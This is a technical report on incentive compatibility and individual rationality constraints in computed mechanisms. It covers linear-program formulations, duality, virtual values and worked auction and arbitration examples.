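# Incentive Compatibility and Ex Post Individual Rationality as Constraints in Computed Mechanisms

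## Truthful reporting and voluntary participation: the basic terms

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules for a collective decision when the people affected hold information that the rule-maker lacks. For example, an auctioneer does not know how much bidders are willing to pay. The auctioneer can ask, but bidders may understate this amount if doing so gets them a better result. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome and payments, and the designer looks for one that works well even though everyone answers in their own interest.

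Economists have mostly derived such rules by hand, for whole classes of problems at once. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2014) describes an alternative, dating from 2002, in which a computer searches for the best rule for one particular problem. The designer supplies the agents, their possible preferences, the probabilities of those preferences and an objective such as revenue or welfare. Two requirements restrict the search. Incentive compatibility means that agents find it in their interest to report truthfully, and individual rationality (IR) means that they are willing to take part. Both requirements come in weaker and stricter versions. A stricter version can never improve the best attainable result, since it only removes candidate rules, but how much it worsens that result varies greatly from problem to problem.

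### One seller and two bidders

Suppose a seller owns one painting and faces two bidders. A bidder's *type* is the private information that determines its preferences, which here is the value it places on the painting. A *type profile* lists one type for each bidder. The seller does not know the profile but has a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible profiles. Each bidder's value is 20 or 100 with equal probability, independently of the other's. The possible outcomes are that the first bidder gets the painting, the second gets it, or the seller keeps it.

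In a *direct mechanism*, each bidder reports its type, and the mechanism maps every profile of reports to outcome probabilities and payments. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) analysed the seller's problem in this form and assumed that utility is linear in money, so a bidder's utility is its value times its probability of winning, minus its expected payment. A bidder with value 100 who wins half the time and pays 30 on average has a utility of 20. Linearity also means that bidders are risk neutral, so they care about the average payment and ignore how much it varies.

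The seller would like to give the painting to the bidder with the higher value and charge that bidder its full value. This fails if the seller relies on the bidders' reports. A bidder with value 100 who reports truthfully pays 100 whenever it wins, so it gains nothing. If it reports 20 instead, and the seller breaks ties by a coin toss, it wins a quarter of the time against a truthful rival and pays only 20 when it wins, for an expected gain of 20.

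### The revelation principle

The seller does not have to use a direct mechanism. It could take sealed bids, raise a price until one bidder remains, or haggle over several rounds. Such games can be arbitrarily complicated, so a computer could not search through all of them. The revelation principle makes that search unnecessary. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has truthful reporting as an equilibrium and gives everyone the same expected utility.

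A first-price auction, in which the higher sealed bid wins and the winner pays its own bid, shows why. Suppose, for this example only, that each of the two bidders' values is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium each bidder bids half its value. Now suppose the seller asks for values instead of bids, halves each report, and enters the results as bids in the same auction. A bidder who reports truthfully gets the bid it would have chosen, so it has no reason to misreport. The designer can do the same with any equilibrium strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, call this an interface layer, which takes in true types and plays the original game on each agent's behalf. An agent who could gain by lying to the layer could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium.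 Agents are also as willing to take part as before, because their utilities are the same.

Allan Gibbard published the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it later in the decade to agents who are uncertain about one another's types. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, stressed that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. Researchers optimize over them because the mathematics is manageable, then translate the result into a more realistic mechanism, such as an ascending auction.

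The principle does not rule out that a direct mechanism has other equilibria besides the truthful one, and these may have worse results. Conitzer and Sandholm also note computational difficulties when the sets of types and outcomes are very large, as when bidders can value every bundle of many items differently.

### Two standards of truthfulness

Write $u_i(\theta_i; r_i, r_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s expected utility when its true type is $\theta_i$, it reports $r_i$ and the others report $r_{-i}$. The expectation here covers only the mechanism's own lottery, if it has one. A mechanism satisfies *dominant-strategy incentive compatibility* (DSIC) if truth-telling is best for each agent whatever the others report:

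$$u_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(\theta_i; r_i, r_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } \theta_i, r_i, r_{-i}.$$

It satisfies *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC) if truth-telling is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and truthful reports by them:

$$E[u_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \mid \theta_i] \ge E[u_i(\theta_i; r_i, \theta_{-i}) \mid \theta_i] \quad \text{for all } \theta_i, r_i.$$

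DSIC implies BIC, because an inequality that holds for every report by the others also holds on average. The standard example of a DSIC mechanism is the second-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A bidder's report affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it wins, so reporting truthfully is always optimal.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates the gap between the two standards with a trading example small enough to check by hand. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 100 or 20, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose a mediator recommends trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at the price halfway between the two values. A seller with value 0 expects 30 from reporting honestly but 45 from claiming 80, so the plan is not even BIC. Myerson makes it BIC by lowering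 the probability of trade to 5/6 when the reports are (0, 20) or (80, 100), with prices of 20 and 80 respectively. Reports of 0 and 100 still lead to certain trade at 50. The low-value seller now expects 33.33 from either report. But if that seller learned before reporting that the buyer had reported 100, he would expect 5/6 × 80, or about 67, from lying and only 50 from telling the truth. The plan is therefore not DSIC, and it works only while the mediator keeps the reports confidential.

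DSIC has practical advantages. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that it does not require that anyone know the prior or that types stay secret, and that an agent should still tell the truth when others behave irrationally. They add that the designer often has to accept a lower objective value in exchange for this robustness. DSIC also does not guarantee honest behaviour. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron and Schoepflin, 2025) reports that bidders misreport in sealed-bid second-price auctions and seem to do so less when the price rises in the open, although the theory predicts the same outcome in both formats.

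Some authors use a third term, *ex post incentive compatibility*, which means that truth-telling is best for each agent at every type profile, provided the others are truthful. In a direct mechanism, this is equivalent to DSIC when each agent's value depends only on its own type. Any reports the others make would be truthful at some type profile, and their true types do not affect the agent's value, so truth-telling is best for the agent even if the others lie.

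The equivalence no longer holds when values depend on other people's information. Myerson separates uncertainty about preferences, such as how much a rival enjoys looking at the painting, from uncertainty about quality, such as whether the rival knows that it is a copy. In the second case, one bidder's false report can mislead the seller about what the painting is worth to the other. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) observes that the seller might then overcharge an honest bidder, and *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) adds that this bidder may not know its own true value. Truth-telling cannot be dominant here, so ex post incentive compatibility is the strongest standard left.

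### Three moments for deciding whether to take part

Whether an agent will take part depends on what it knows when it decides. Let $U_i(\theta)$ be agent $i$'s utility at type profile $\theta$ when everyone reports truthfully, and let its utility from staying out be zero.

| Version | When the agent decides | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante IR | Before it learns its own type | $E[U_i(\theta)] \ge 0$ |
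| Interim IR | When it knows its own type but not the others' | $E[U_i(\theta) \mid \theta_i] \ge 0$ for every $\theta_i$ |
| Ex post IR | When all types are known | $U_i(\theta) \ge 0$ for every $\theta$ |

Each version implies the one above it in the table, by averaging. An agent that doesn't lose at any type profile cannot lose on average over the others' types, and an agent that expects no loss for any of its own types expects none before learning its type. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, sort notions of efficiency by the same stages and show that agents may unanimously reject a rule that is efficient subject to incentive constraints.

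The converse implications do not hold. Suppose the seller always sells the painting to the first bidder for 50. That bidder's average value is 60, so before learning its value it expects to gain 10, and ex ante IR holds. If it then learns that its value is 20, it expects to lose 30 and would rather stay out, which violates interim IR.

A mechanism can satisfy interim IR but violate ex post IR. Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction and adds a side bet with the first bidder. The seller pays the first bidder 30 if the second bidder reports 20, and collects 30 from the first bidder if the second reports 100. The two reports are equally likely, so the bet is worth zero on average and interim IR still holds. The first bidder's own report doesn't affect the bet, so truth-telling remains dominant. But whenever the second bidder's value is 100, the first bidder gains nothing from the auction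 and loses 30 on the bet, which violates ex post IR. If bidders can walk away once they see the result, the seller will not collect the 30.

A single agent has no other agents' types to be uncertain about, so interim and ex post IR coincide, and so do BIC and DSIC. Conitzer and Sandholm use this to prove hardness results for all versions of these constraints at once.

### When the mechanism itself draws lots

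Many computed mechanisms are randomized, and for these "ex post" can mean two things. Conitzer and Sandholm fix the type profile and average over the mechanism's lottery. Ron and Schoepflin call a property ex post only if it holds for every deterministic mechanism that the lottery might select. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, call the averaged condition at each profile "individually rational" and reserve "ex-post" for the stricter one. This report uses "ex post IR" for the averaged condition and *IR in every realization* for the stricter one.

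Suppose both bidders report 100, a coin toss decides who gets the painting, and each pays 40 either way. Each has an expected utility of 10, so the averaged condition holds, but the loser of the toss has paid 40 for nothing. The seller can fix this by charging the winner 80 and the loser nothing. Babaioff and colleagues give the general version for trade between one buyer and one seller, which divides each expected payment by the probability of trade and requires payment only if trade occurs. Expected payments stay the same, and so do the incentives to report truthfully. When agents are risk neutral, this repair makes it easy to satisfy the ex post condition as well as the averaged one, but it is only available if the mechanism can use payments.

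Truthfulness has the same two readings. A *truthful-in-expectation* mechanism makes honesty best on average over its lottery, while a *universally truthful* one makes it best for every outcome of the lottery. The weaker form assumes that agents are risk neutral, which critics have called too strong an assumption. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) gives a general transformation that removes this assumption without changing the allocation rule. The randomized mechanisms in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010) combine the two readings, since honesty is best only on average but a truthful agent never loses in any realization.

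### Outside options

An agent's *outside option* is the utility it gets by staying out. This is zero for the two bidders, who would neither receive the painting nor pay anything. Conitzer and Sandholm set it to zero for every type and argue that this loses no generality, because adding a constant to an agent's utility for a given type does not change its decisions. Without such a floor on utility, a designer who wants revenue could demand unlimited payments.

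When the outside option varies with the type, the designer has to subtract the value of each type's own outside option. A seller who takes part in a mechanism as an agent already owns the object, so Babaioff and colleagues require that it end up with at least its own value $v_s$. If trade happens with probability $x$, the seller's expected receipts must be at least $v_s x$. For a given trade, participation is therefore hardest to secure from the seller with the highest value and the buyer with the lowest.

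### What a constraint costs

The *first-best* is the highest value the objective could reach if all types were public. With voluntary participation, a seller who knew both bidders' values would collect the higher one, which is 100 with probability 3/4 and 20 with probability 1/4, or 80 on average.

A seller who has to ask gets less. Let a bidder with value 20 win with probability $q$ and one with value 100 win with probability $Q$, both averaged over the rival's type. Interim IR limits the low type's expected payment to $20q$. The high type could pretend to be low, so BIC obliges the seller to leave it a utility of at least $80q$. This is its *information rent*, the utility an agent must keep so that it reports truthfully. Expected revenue per bidder is then at most

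$$\tfrac12(20q) + \tfrac12(100Q - 80q) = 50Q - 30q.$$

Selling to low types therefore only reduces this bound, so the seller should set $q = 0$. At least one bidder has value 100 with probability 3/4, so total revenue cannot exceed 75. A fixed price of 100, with a coin toss if both bidders accept, earns exactly 75.

The loss from a constraint can be measured against the first-best, where it is 5 here, or against the best mechanism under a weaker constraint. The bound of 75 assumed only BIC and interim IR, while the fixed price satisfies DSIC and IR in every realization, so the stricter constraints cause no further loss in this example. That depends on the two values being independent. When values are correlated, a bidder's type changes the odds it assigns to a side bet on the other bidder's value. *Rigidity in Mechanism Design and its Applications* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2022) recounts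 Crémer and McLean's result that, under a condition on the correlation, a second-price auction with suitable participation fees collects the entire first-best welfare as revenue. Those fees satisfy interim IR, but ex post IR would forbid charging them to a bidder who doesn't win the painting.

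## Writing the constraints as a linear program

The bound of 75 for the painting took only a few lines of algebra because each bidder had two possible values. With more bidders, types or outcomes, the algebra becomes unmanageable. A computer can solve the problem instead if the designer states it as a *linear program*, which means maximizing a linear function of unknown numbers subject to linear inequalities. Conitzer and Sandholm wrote the first such program for mechanism design in 2002, for agents who could not make payments. They later added payments and participation constraints, for a self-interested designer.

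### The unknowns and the objective

The designer begins with a finite set of outcomes $O$, $n$ agents and a finite set of types for each agent. The prior $\gamma(\theta)$ gives the probability of each type profile $\theta$. Agent $i$ with type $\theta_i$ values outcome $o$ at $v_i(\theta_i, o)$, before any payment. In the painting example, $v_1(100, o)$ is 100 if the first bidder gets the painting under outcome $o$, and 0 otherwise.

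The unknowns are the probability $p(o \mid \theta)$ of each outcome $o$ at each profile $\theta$ of reports, and each agent $i$'s payment $\pi_i(\theta)$, which is negative if the agent receives money. The painting example has four profiles, three outcomes and two agents, so it has twelve unknown probabilities and eight unknown payments. Each payment is a single number, even at profiles where a lottery decides the outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the mechanism need not randomize payments when the agents and the designer are risk neutral.

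The probabilities have to make sense as probabilities:

$$p(o \mid \theta) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{o \in O} p(o \mid \theta) = 1 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The designer then maximizes

$$\sum_{\theta} \gamma(\theta) \Big[ \sum_{o} p(o \mid \theta)\, g(\theta, o) + \sum_{i} \pi_i(\theta) \Big],$$

where $g(\theta, o)$ is the worth of outcome $o$ to the designer, apart from the payments. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the objective is expected revenue. A designer who wants to maximize the agents' total value instead drops the payment term and sets $g(\theta, o)$ to the sum of the $v_i(\theta_i, o)$. If the agents' payments leave the group and count as a loss, the payment term stays in with a minus sign.

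### The four families of inequalities

In terms of these unknowns, the expected utility of an agent $i$ with type $\theta_i$ that reports $r_i$ is

$$u_i(\theta_i; r_i, r_{-i}) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid r_i, r_{-i})\, v_i(\theta_i, o) - \pi_i(r_i, r_{-i}).$$

The reports determine the outcome probabilities and the payment, while the true type determines only how much the agent values each outcome. The agent's utility is linear in the unknown probabilities and payment because the values are known and no two unknowns are multiplied together. All four constraints are built from this utility expression.

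Ex post IR is one inequality for each agent and each type profile:

$$u_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i, \theta. \tag{ex post IR}$$

Interim IR averages these over the others' types, so there is one inequality for each agent and each of its own types:

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \gamma(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i. \tag{interim IR}$$

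Here $\gamma(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ assigns to the others' types once it knows its own. DSIC compares the truth with each alternative report $r_i$ at every profile:

$$u_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge u_i(\theta_i; r_i, \theta_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } i, \theta, r_i. \tag{DSIC}$$

BIC makes the same comparison on average:

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \gamma(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \gamma(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(\theta_i; r_i, \theta_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i, r_i. \tag{BIC}$$

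The designer picks one incentive constraint and one participation constraint, in any combination, and can add other requirements to the program if they are also linear. For example, the designer can rule out a deficit by requiring the payments at each profile to sum to at least zero, a condition known as *weak budget balance*.

If IR must hold in every realization, the payment has to vary with the result of the lottery, so the program needs different unknowns. Let $m_i(o, \theta)$ be agent $i$'s payment under outcome $o$ multiplied by the probability of $o$. The condition becomes $p(o \mid \theta)\, v_i(\theta_i, o) - m_i(o, \theta) \ge 0$ for every outcome, which is linear in $p$ and $m_i$. Without payments, this condition forces the probability of an outcome to zero whenever some agent would rather stay out than accept it.

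### Where beliefs enter

The ex post IR and DSIC inequalities contain no probabilities except those of the mechanism's own lottery, so the prior affects only the objective. If the designer gets the prior wrong, the mechanism may earn less than it could have, but agents will still be willing to take part and report truthfully. In the interim IR and BIC inequalities, agents' beliefs are coefficients of the unknowns, so a mechanism computed from the wrong prior can violate the true constraints.

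The coefficients $\gamma(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)$ vary with $\theta_i$ only when types are correlated. In the earlier side bet, the first bidder receives 30 if the second reports 20 and pays 30 if the second reports 100. With independent values, this bet is worth zero to both types of the first bidder. If the two values instead match with probability 0.8, a first bidder with value 20 expects to gain $0.8 \times 30 - 0.2 \times 30 = 18$ from the bet, and one with value 100 expects to lose 18.

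Both sides of the BIC inequality use the true type's beliefs, because lying changes how the mechanism responds but not what the agent believes about the others.

### Counting the inequalities

Suppose each of $n$ agents has at most $T$ types, so there are at most $T^n$ profiles. Conitzer and Sandholm give the following upper bounds on the number of inequalities.

| Constraint | Upper limit | $n=3$, $T=8$ | $n=6$, $T=8$ |
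|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post IR | $nT^n$ | 1,536 | 1,572,864 |
| Interim IR | $nT$ | 24 | 48 |
| DSIC | $nT^{n+1}$ | 12,288 | 12,582,912 |
| BIC | $nT^2$ | 192 | 384 |

The DSIC and BIC constraint counts include the trivial comparison of a truthful report with itself. Excluding it reduces the counts for three agents from 12,288 to 10,752 for DSIC and from 192 to 168 for BIC.

BIC and interim IR need far fewer inequalities, but the program can still be large because it has up to $T^n|O|$ probabilities and $nT^n$ payments to find. If six bidders with eight types each compete for one item, there are seven outcomes, including the one where the seller keeps it, and about 3.4 million unknowns, even though BIC and interim IR together need only 432 inequalities.

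*A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, 2018) uses a more compact description when bidders' types are independent. Its unknowns are each type's probability of winning an item and its payment, both averaged over the other bidders' types. With three bidders, eight types each and one item, there are only 24 probabilities and 24 payments. However, some actual mechanism has to produce these averages. In the painting example, a high value cannot guarantee a win for both bidders, because both may have high values at once. The earlier calculation therefore used the fact that the probability of at least one bidder having value 100 is 3/4. The set of achievable averages is convex, but describing it can take many more inequalities.

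Some inequalities follow from others, as Conitzer notes in the lecture slides *Automated mechanism design*, and the designer can leave out the implied ones. When a single item is for sale and types are values on a line, the designer only needs to check that no type gains by reporting the next value up or down. These local constraints imply that higher types win at least as often as lower ones, so if a bidder with value 3 would not gain by reporting 2, and a bidder with value 2 would not gain by reporting 1, then a bidder with value 3 would not gain by reporting 1 either. Participation needs checking only for the lowest type, because any higher type could imitate it and do at least as well. With three bidders and eight values, this leaves 2,688 DSIC constraints and 192 ex post IR constraints.

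Selling several items makes the linear program much larger. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, point out that $n$ bidders and $m$ items with $k$ possible values per item give $k^{nm}$ profiles. With three bidders, two items and eight possible values per item, each bidder has 64 types and DSIC requires about 50 million constraints.

The program also needs a finite number of types, but values such as willingness to pay can vary continuously, so designers usually round them to a grid. Cai and colleagues show that a sufficiently fine grid brings the optimal revenue as close as desired to that of the continuous problem. But a finer grid means more types, and with three agents, doubling $T$ from 8 to 16 multiplies the upper bound on the number of DSIC constraints by 16.

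### Computing time and lotteries

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, for a fixed number of agents, a computer can find an optimal randomized mechanism in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The proof consists of the linear program and the counts of its variables and constraints. If $n$ is fixed, $T^n$ is a fixed power of $T$, so the program has polynomial size, and polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs have existed since 1979. The theorem holds with or without payments, for DSIC or BIC, for ex post or interim IR, and for correlated types. It does not cover a growing number of agents, because the program grows exponentially with that number.

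The number of arithmetic steps in the older algorithms also depends on how many digits the input numbers have. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has announced a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which removes this dependence. With such an algorithm, recording values and probabilities more precisely would not increase the number of steps, but the exponential growth with the number of agents would remain.

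A designer who does not want a lottery can make the mechanism deterministic by requiring every $p(o \mid \theta)$ to be 0 or 1. The problem is then a *mixed integer program*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers while others, here the payments, can take any value. The polynomial-time guarantee no longer applies, and finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete in many cases.

Ruling out lotteries can also lower the objective. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example without payments in which one agent has two equally likely types, A and B, and a second agent has only one type. Their values for three outcomes are as follows.

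| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, type A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent, type B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Second agent | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If types were public, the designer would choose outcome 3 for type A and outcome 1 for type B, for an average total value of 6. But type A gets no value from outcome 3 and would report B to get a value of 1. The best deterministic mechanism gives type A outcome 2 instead, which lowers the average to 5. A lottery can give type A outcome 2 or outcome 3 with equal probability. Type A's expected value is then 1 whether or not it lies, and the average total value rises to 5.5.

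### Staying out as a report

The participation constraints compare truth-telling with a utility of zero, while the incentive constraints compare it with another report. Cai and colleagues put both in the same form by adding a report, $\varnothing$, that stands for staying out. An agent that reports $\varnothing$ gets no item and pays nothing, so its utility is zero. Interim IR is then the BIC constraint that no type gains by reporting $\varnothing$.

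Jiang and colleagues do the same for the stricter pair of constraints. They set an agent's allocation and payment to zero whenever it reports $\varnothing$, whatever the others report, so the DSIC constraint against reporting $\varnothing$ is the ex post IR constraint. With three agents and eight types, each agent has nine possible reports at each profile, including $\varnothing$. The limit is therefore $3 \times 512 \times 9 = 13,824$ constraints, the sum of the earlier limits for DSIC and ex post IR.

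With this shortcut, BIC constraints give interim IR and DSIC constraints give ex post IR. A designer who wants BIC with ex post IR has to write the participation constraints separately, because a BIC constraint applies only to an average over the others' types. Every real type can report $\varnothing$, but no agent has $\varnothing$ as its true type, so the program needs no incentive constraints for $\varnothing$ itself.

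### Pricing the constraints for one buyer

Treating participation as one more report helps to show which constraints limit revenue, and by how much. Suppose a seller offers one item to one buyer, whose value is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities that the two types get the item, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be their payments. The seller maximizes $0.6\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2$ subject to

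$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1 - \pi_1 &\ge 0 && \text{(type 1 takes part)}\\
2x_2 - \pi_2 &\ge 0 && \text{(type 2 takes part)}\\
2x_2 - \pi_2 &\ge 2x_1 - \pi_1 && \text{(type 2 does not report 1)}\\
x_1 - \pi_1 &\ge x_2 - \pi_2 && \text{(type 1 does not report 2)}
\end{aligned}
$$

with both probabilities between 0 and 1.

If the buyer's type were public, the seller could charge each type its full value and collect the entire surplus, $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$. When the type is private, a fixed price of 2 earns 0.8 and a fixed price of 1 earns 1. At a price of 1, a buyer with value 2 gets a utility of 1. Such a buyer appears with probability 0.4, so the expected information rent is 0.4, which is the entire difference between 1.4 and 1.

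A cleverer scheme with lotteries might conceivably earn more than 1. To rule this out, multiply the third inequality by 0.4 and add the first. After rearranging, the result is

$$0.6\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2 \le 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2 \le 1.$$

The left side is the seller's revenue, so no mechanism that satisfies the constraints can earn more than 1. The multipliers 1 and 0.4 prove that the fixed price of 1 is optimal.

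Finding the non-negative multipliers that give the lowest upper bound is itself a linear program, called the *dual*. By a standard theorem, this lowest bound equals the best attainable revenue. In economic terms, these multipliers are *shadow prices*. Each is the rate at which the optimal revenue rises as its constraint is loosened.

If the seller could tolerate a small gain of $\varepsilon$ from misreporting by type 2, it could charge type 2 $1 + \varepsilon$. Revenue would rise by $0.4\varepsilon$, so the shadow price of the constraint "type 2 does not report 1" is 0.4. If the seller could remove that constraint entirely, perhaps by verifying the buyer's claims, it could charge type 2 its full value and earn 1.4. If instead type 1 would take part even at a loss of $\varepsilon$, the seller could raise both payments by $\varepsilon$, because only the option of imitating type 1 limited type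 2's payment. Revenue would rise by $\varepsilon$, so the shadow price of type 1's participation constraint is 1.

The seller gains nothing from loosening either of the other two constraints. Type 2 already has a utility of 1, so its participation constraint is not binding. Type 1 is indifferent between the two reports, since both give it the item at a price of 1, but letting it misreport would not help the seller.

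### Flow conservation and virtual values

The multipliers in the example had to make each payment's coefficients cancel, because payments can be any positive or negative number and the calculation would otherwise not give a finite bound. For example, $\pi_1$ has a coefficient of 0.6 in the revenue. The constraint that type 2 does not report 1 adds 0.4, and type 1's participation constraint subtracts 1, for a total of zero.

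Cai and colleagues interpret this cancellation as the conservation of a flow. For one bidder, let $f(t)$ be the probability of type $t$, and let $\lambda(t, t')$ be the multiplier on the constraint that type $t$ does not report $t'$. For every type $t$,

$$f(t) + \sum_{t'} \lambda(t', t) = \sum_{t'} \lambda(t, t') + \lambda(t, \varnothing).$$

The left side is the flow into type $t$, which is the type's own probability, supplied by a source, plus the flow from types that might imitate $t$. The right side is the flow out of $t$, either to types that $t$ might imitate or to $\varnothing$, where all flow ends. In the example, 0.4 enters at type 2 and moves to type 1, where another 0.6 enters. The total of 1 then flows to $\varnothing$.

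The flow into $\varnothing$ is 1 for every bidder in every such program because the type probabilities add up to 1. In economic terms, if every type of a bidder would accept a loss of one unit, the seller could raise all of that bidder's payments by one unit without changing what the bidder reports.

Once the payments have cancelled, only the probabilities of winning remain in the bound. For a single item, the coefficient on type $t$'s probability is $f(t)$ times

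$$\Phi(t) = t - \frac{1}{f(t)} \sum_{t'} \lambda(t', t)(t' - t),$$

which is the type's *virtual value*. It is the bidder's actual value minus a correction for the rent that selling to this type leaves to the types that might imitate it. For type 1 in the example,

$$\Phi(1) = 1 - \frac{0.4}{0.6}(2 - 1) = \frac13.$$

There is no higher type that could imitate type 2, so its virtual value equals its actual value of 2. The bound above is therefore $0.6 \times \tfrac13 x_1 + 0.4 \times 2x_2$.

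The virtual value also measures marginal revenue. Lowering the price from 2 to 1 raises revenue from 0.8 to 1, and this gain of 0.2 equals type 1's probability times its virtual value, $0.6 \times \tfrac13$. Since the gain is positive, the seller should also sell to type 1.

In the painting example, the mechanism should not sell to a bidder with value 20, because that bidder's virtual value is $20 - \frac{0.5}{0.5}(100 - 20) = -60$. A bidder with value 100 has a virtual value of 100. Weighting each virtual value by its probability of one half gives the bound of $50Q - 30q$ from the earlier calculation.

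Cai and colleagues prove that, with several bidders, the expected revenue of any mechanism satisfying BIC and interim IR is at most its expected *virtual welfare*, the total virtual value of the bidders who receive items. The two are equal exactly when every constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality. With the best multipliers, an optimal mechanism maximizes virtual welfare at every profile. When there is one item, the mechanism gives it to the bidder with the highest virtual value. If all the virtual values are negative, the seller keeps the item. Myerson derived this rule in 1981 by a different method.

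Maximizing virtual welfare can fail to give a truthful mechanism when a higher type has a lower virtual value. Suppose half of the buyers with value 2 in the one-buyer example instead have value 10, so that the values 1, 2 and 10 have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If each type could imitate only the next lower type, the virtual values would be $\tfrac13$, $-6$ and 10. Maximizing virtual welfare would then mean selling to types 1 and 10 but not to type 2, for an apparent revenue of 2.2. No truthful mechanism can do this, because type 2 would report 1.

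*Ironing* fixes this by adding the same flow in both directions between types 1 and 2. Flow is still conserved, but the virtual value of type 1 falls and that of type 2 rises. A flow of 0.95 each way brings both to their average of $-1.25$. The best rule is then to sell only to type 10, and the bound falls to 2, the revenue from a fixed price of 10.

Because flow can be added this way, the optimal multipliers are not always unique. In the original example with values 1 and 2, adding up to 0.2 units of flow in both directions leaves the bound at 1. Cai and colleagues warn that relaxing a constraint with a positive multiplier is certain to help only if the optimal dual solution is unique. In this example, loosening the constraint that type 2 does not report 1 gains only 0.4 per unit, the smallest of that constraint's optimal multipliers.

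### Flows as bounds on revenue

Any flow that satisfies conservation gives a valid upper bound on revenue, even if it is not the best flow. For auctions of several items, where exact solutions are rarely available, Cai and colleagues choose a flow by hand and compare simple mechanisms with the resulting bound. When a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of independent item values, they show that one of two simple mechanisms always earns at least an eighth of the best revenue possible under BIC, up from a previous guarantee of one sixty-ninth. Both mechanisms are deterministic and satisfy DSIC, so requiring DSIC instead of BIC in these auctions reduces the best possible revenue by at most seven eighths. *A Simple Mechanism for a Budget-Constrained Buyer* (2018) found that the same flow also works for a single buyer whose values are correlated across items.

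Under DSIC and ex post IR, each bidder has a separate flow for every profile of the others' reports. The source sends each type an amount of flow equal to the probability of the full profile. If bidders' types are independent, multiplying a BIC flow by the probability of each profile of the others' reports gives a DSIC flow for that profile. The virtual values stay the same, so every upper bound on BIC revenue is also an upper bound on DSIC revenue. The designer can then try to tighten the bound by choosing a different flow for each profile.

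The number of multipliers grows with the number of DSIC constraints, so large auctions are as hard to handle through the dual as through the original program. Jiang and colleagues train neural networks to generate the flows instead. They build conservation into the networks, so the bound is valid even when a network is badly trained, though it is then loose.

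## Small cases solved exactly

*Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* reports the first experiments with such programs. Its software used CPLEX 8.0, a commercial optimization package, to find optimal mechanisms for a divorce settlement, several auctions and some public projects. Conitzer gives the numbers in a thesis chapter. Most of these problems have so few types that a reader can check the results by hand and work out some combinations of constraints that the software did not try.

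### Dividing a painting without payments

A divorcing husband and wife own a painting, and an arbitrator must decide what happens to it. The arbitrator can give it to either of them, keep it in joint ownership and have it hung in a museum, or burn it. Each party is strongly attached to the painting (the high type) with probability 0.2 and weakly attached (the low type) with probability 0.8. Their utilities are as follows.

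| | Gets the painting | Other party gets it | Joint ownership | Burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low type | 2 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| High type | 100 | 0 | 50 | −10 |

If types were public, the arbitrator would give the painting to a high type whenever there was one, which happens with probability 0.36. The first-best welfare is therefore $0.36 \times 100 + 0.64 \times 2 = 37.28$.

In the first version, the arbitrator cannot use payments. Low types also like having the painting, so they will claim to be high if doing so gets them the painting more often. Under DSIC and without lotteries, the software found nothing better than always giving the painting to the husband, which yields expected welfare of $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 2 = 21.6$. The best deterministic mechanism under BIC is different and less intuitive.

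| | Husband reports low | Husband reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Wife reports low | Joint ownership | Husband gets it |
| Wife reports high | Wife gets it | Arbitrator burns it |

The threat of burning the painting separates the types. A low-type husband who tells the truth expects $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. If he claims to be high, he gets the painting when his wife is low and loses 10 when she is high, so he expects $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 10 = -0.4$. A high-type husband values the painting at 100, so the same risk matters less to him, and he expects 78 from telling the truth and 40 from claiming to be low. Welfare rises to 32.48, even though the arbitrator burns the painting in 4% of cases.

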